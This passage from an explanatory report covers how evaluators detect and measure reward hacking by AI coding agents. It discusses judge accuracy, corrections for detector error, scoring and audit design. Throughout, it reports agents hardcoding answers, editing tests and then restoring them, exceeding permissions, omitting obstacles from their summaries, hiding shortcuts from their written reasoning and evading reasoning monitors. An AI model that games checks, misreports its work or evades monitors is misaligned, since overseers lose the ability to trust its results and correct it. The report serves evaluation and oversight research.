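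On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents produced five clear hacks, but only two fitted that pattern. Another two failed even the visible tests, because Claude had hardcoded the answers to only some of them. In the fifth, Gemini edited the test script, but its program was correct and passed every test. The pattern also flagged four programs that were not hacks but were too slow or missed an unusual case. These numbers are small, but they show why auditors need to check both rejected and correct outputs.

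A language model that judged the final programs did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed none of the known hacks and raised one false alarm. Across all the results from Codex and Claude, including problems with faulty tests, it missed 2 of 12 confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other programs. But people mainly reviewed programs that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably not appear in these figures.

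Judges may do worse on more complex work. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs. METR's automated judge missed about one hack in six and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If those rates applied to all 789 runs, the judge would correctly flag 15 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs. Without review, those 50 or so flags would put the number of hacks at nearly three times the true figure.

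*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder test called TRACE. It has 517 records of coding conversations, 268 of which contain a hack. An AI model wrote the records and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it compared several.

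The paper describes the second result as detecting 63% of all hacks, but that figure is a macro F1 score. For hacks, F1 combines the share the detector caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for honest runs. On the full dataset, a detector that flagged nothing would still score 33%. A score of 63% could mean that the detector caught 35% of hacks with no false alarms, or that it caught 63% of hacks and wrongly flagged 37% of honest runs. Evaluators need to know which, so a report should give the rates of missed hacks and false alarms separately.

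The judges were also fairly good at identifying edited tests but poor at identifying leaked information or misuse of tools. They sometimes excused a hack because the user had accepted the work or because the agent had openly described the shortcut. An audit that relied on such a judge would overstate the share of hacks that are test edits and might miss a shift toward subtler exploits.

Judges did far better in Ghosh's main experiment. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the agents' actions and code caught 27. Each method flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, mostly because of real rule-bending or attempts to use the network. The judge probably found the cheats so easily because each one was a visible special case in a short program. The judge also came from the same model family as the agents.

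The finished program doesn't always show what happened during a run. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original, so only a record of each action shows the edit.

### When the detector's accuracy depends on the budget

A detector that misses half of all exploits can still show a trend if it misses half at every budget. But suppose exploits make up 10% of failures at both a low and a high budget, and the detector catches 50% of them at the low budget and 90% at the high one. The measured share then rises from 5% to 9%, although the true share has not changed.

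A judge could easily be biased toward finding more errors at larger budgets, because longer runs contain more actions and reasoning to examine. The bias could also go the other way if the judge overlooks an exploit in a very long log. Evaluators need to check the judge against human labels separately at each budget. They should also avoid telling auditors which budget produced an output, although auditors can often infer it from the length of the log.

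If the detector's error rates are known, evaluators can correct for them. Let q be the share of failures that the detector flags, d the share of real cases that it catches, and f the share of other failures that it wrongly flags. The true share is

p = (q − f)/(d − f).

Suppose a detector has the same error rates as Ghosh's fixed rules, so d is 49% and f is 2.5%. If it flags 11.8% of failures, the true share is about 20%. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, so detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with this detector would take about 620 failures per budget instead of 200.

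### Scores for exploits and wrong answers

An evaluation can show how much of a result depends on exploits by publishing two scores, one that counts exploits as successes and one that counts them as failures. If all 60 fabricated or exploited outputs that the verifier accepted in case A above were exploits, the system would score 76% with exploits counted as successes and 70% with them counted as failures. Publishing both scores also helps when people disagree about whether something, such as copying a public bug fix, is an exploit.

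If no exploit earns credit, the two scores are identical however often agents try exploits. *SWE-Marathon* therefore reports attempted, submitted and successful exploits separately, and states that its rates are lower bounds. An AI judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores of at least 0.3 counted as attempts, and those of at least 0.85 as submitted exploits.

For questions that a model can decline to answer, scoring can penalize guesses. Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that evaluators tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

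p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and with a threshold of 75% it costs three. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of zero, so a guess can never lower the score.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the apparent effect of a larger budget. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.2 gave more correct answers at extra-high effort than at medium, but also more wrong ones. Its score falls from 0 to −1 with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, and from −76 to −91 with a penalty of three. Claude Opus 4.6's score with a one-point penalty rises from 3 to 13 between no reasoning and maximum effort, although its accuracy hardly changes. These figures are only illustrative, since the models might have declined more questions if they had known about the penalty.

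The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it does, as it does for code that passes its tests. Evaluators can avoid choosing a penalty by publishing the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so readers can calculate any score they want. But a wrong date counts as one wrong answer whether or not it comes with an invented source. The collision index has the same limitation.

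### What companies and evaluators publish

Developers and independent testers now commonly report how often models cheat or exceed their instructions. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The security company Gray Swan ranks 20 models by how often they take shortcuts on everyday tasks. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a French news report.

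These are rates per attempt, which is the more important of the two figures. But one rate per model can't show whether a larger budget would raise or lower that rate. A rate of zero also needs a sample size, because zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3%.

The denominator of an error rate can also be unclear. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests on 5% of a set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether that was 5% of all tasks or of those on which the model passed the visible tests. In their own data, the rate for the same programs is 4.2% with the first denominator and 8.7% with the second. As budgets grow and more programs pass the visible tests, the two rates can move in opposite directions.

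*EvilGenie* uses only one time limit, ten minutes per problem, and Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that a longer limit could either increase or reduce hacking.

Reporting different behaviours separately can reveal changes that might cancel out in a single misbehaviour score. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

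When a model doesn't mention an obstacle it met, a user can mistake its failure for success. The model may simply have written a poor summary, rather than tried to deceive. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which fits that explanation but doesn't rule out others. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes omissions more common.

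### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of motive

A model's written reasoning can help auditors find exploits. Ghosh cites a study of two recurring hacks in which a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of cases, while one that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60%. But how a model writes about its shortcuts can change even if it takes just as many.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that had this effect. The model's written reasoning was accidentally subject to a penalty for taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, signs of reward hacking in the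 model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

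The model may have stopped mentioning the shortcut only because training made certain words less likely, so the experiment doesn't show that it was trying to hide anything. Even when a model openly gives a reason for an action, that reason may not be what caused it. A comparison run without the suspected motive is still the better test.

The amount of reasoning also affects what a monitor can find. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning, mostly when told to. This risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a monitor would be less reliable at small budgets than at large ones, and an evaluation could wrongly conclude that longer reasoning causes exploits when it only makes them easier to detect.

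One way around the problem is to measure how early the model can pass, instead of relying on what it writes in its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes a method that cuts the reasoning short at several points, makes the model answer, and checks how often the answer already passes. Early success is suspicious because a model that has found a loophole needs little reasoning to pass. But a model that has memorized the answer, or finds the problem easy, will also pass early. The method therefore identifies runs worth auditing but doesn't show why the model passed early.

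### Cost, disagreement and evasion

Running every task at several budgets can be expensive. A full run of *SWE-Marathon* costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a single attempt can cost hundreds. Ghosh's whole series of experiments, by contrast, cost $318 in model fees.

Evaluators can often measure errors at smaller budgets without new runs. If they have drawn 100 samples per task, they can use random subsets to calculate the results for smaller budgets. For a long agent run, they can save the work at intervals and grade each version. This shows how the run would have turned out if it had been stopped early, though an agent that knows it has little time might behave differently.

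Human auditing also takes a lot of time. If each failure takes 15 minutes to classify, 200 failures at each of two budgets take 100 hours. A model can make the first pass, with people checking everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. If people check 300 unflagged outputs and find no exploits, the true rate among unflagged outputs is probably below 1%. A team without time for this could audit only the smallest and largest budgets, but it might miss a trend that reverses at budgets in between.

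People will also disagree about some labels. The engineers who labelled the TRACE records had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether a record contained a hack, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The engineers rejected AI-written examples more often when the category was subjective, such as making code needlessly complex. The boundary of reward hacking is also unclear in *EvilGenie*. Its GPT-5 judge classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking under a strict definition, but 25.3% under one that included programs relying on rough rules that work for only some inputs.

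Where the boundary of an error category is disputed, evaluators can publish results under both a strict and a broad definition. If the category's share of failures rises with the budget under both, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. Evaluators should also report the failures they couldn't classify. *SWE-Marathon* examined 746 failures and left out 141 infrastructure crashes and 79 runs with too little evidence. Reward hacking made up 15.4% of the remaining 526. If the 79 unclear runs are included, the share could be anywhere from 13%, if none involved hacking, to 26%, if all did.

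The hardest problem is that models may learn to avoid whatever an audit checks for. Google's training run shows how this can happen to categories based on a model's words. Categories based on actions and results are harder to evade, because an agent that edits a test or submits a wrong program leaves evidence that doesn't depend on what it says. Ghosh also disguised 140 scripted cheats, for example by encoding the test values, and the AI judge caught them all without flagging any of 20 harmless decoys. This is encouraging, but a person designed the disguises, and a model trained against the judge might find better ones.

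Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the audit's labels out of training and changing the hidden tests between evaluations. They can also plant known exploits in some tasks and check whether the audit detects when a model uses them. If the audit catches a smaller share of these uses with each new model, a falling rate of detected exploits may reflect a weaker audit rather than a better model.
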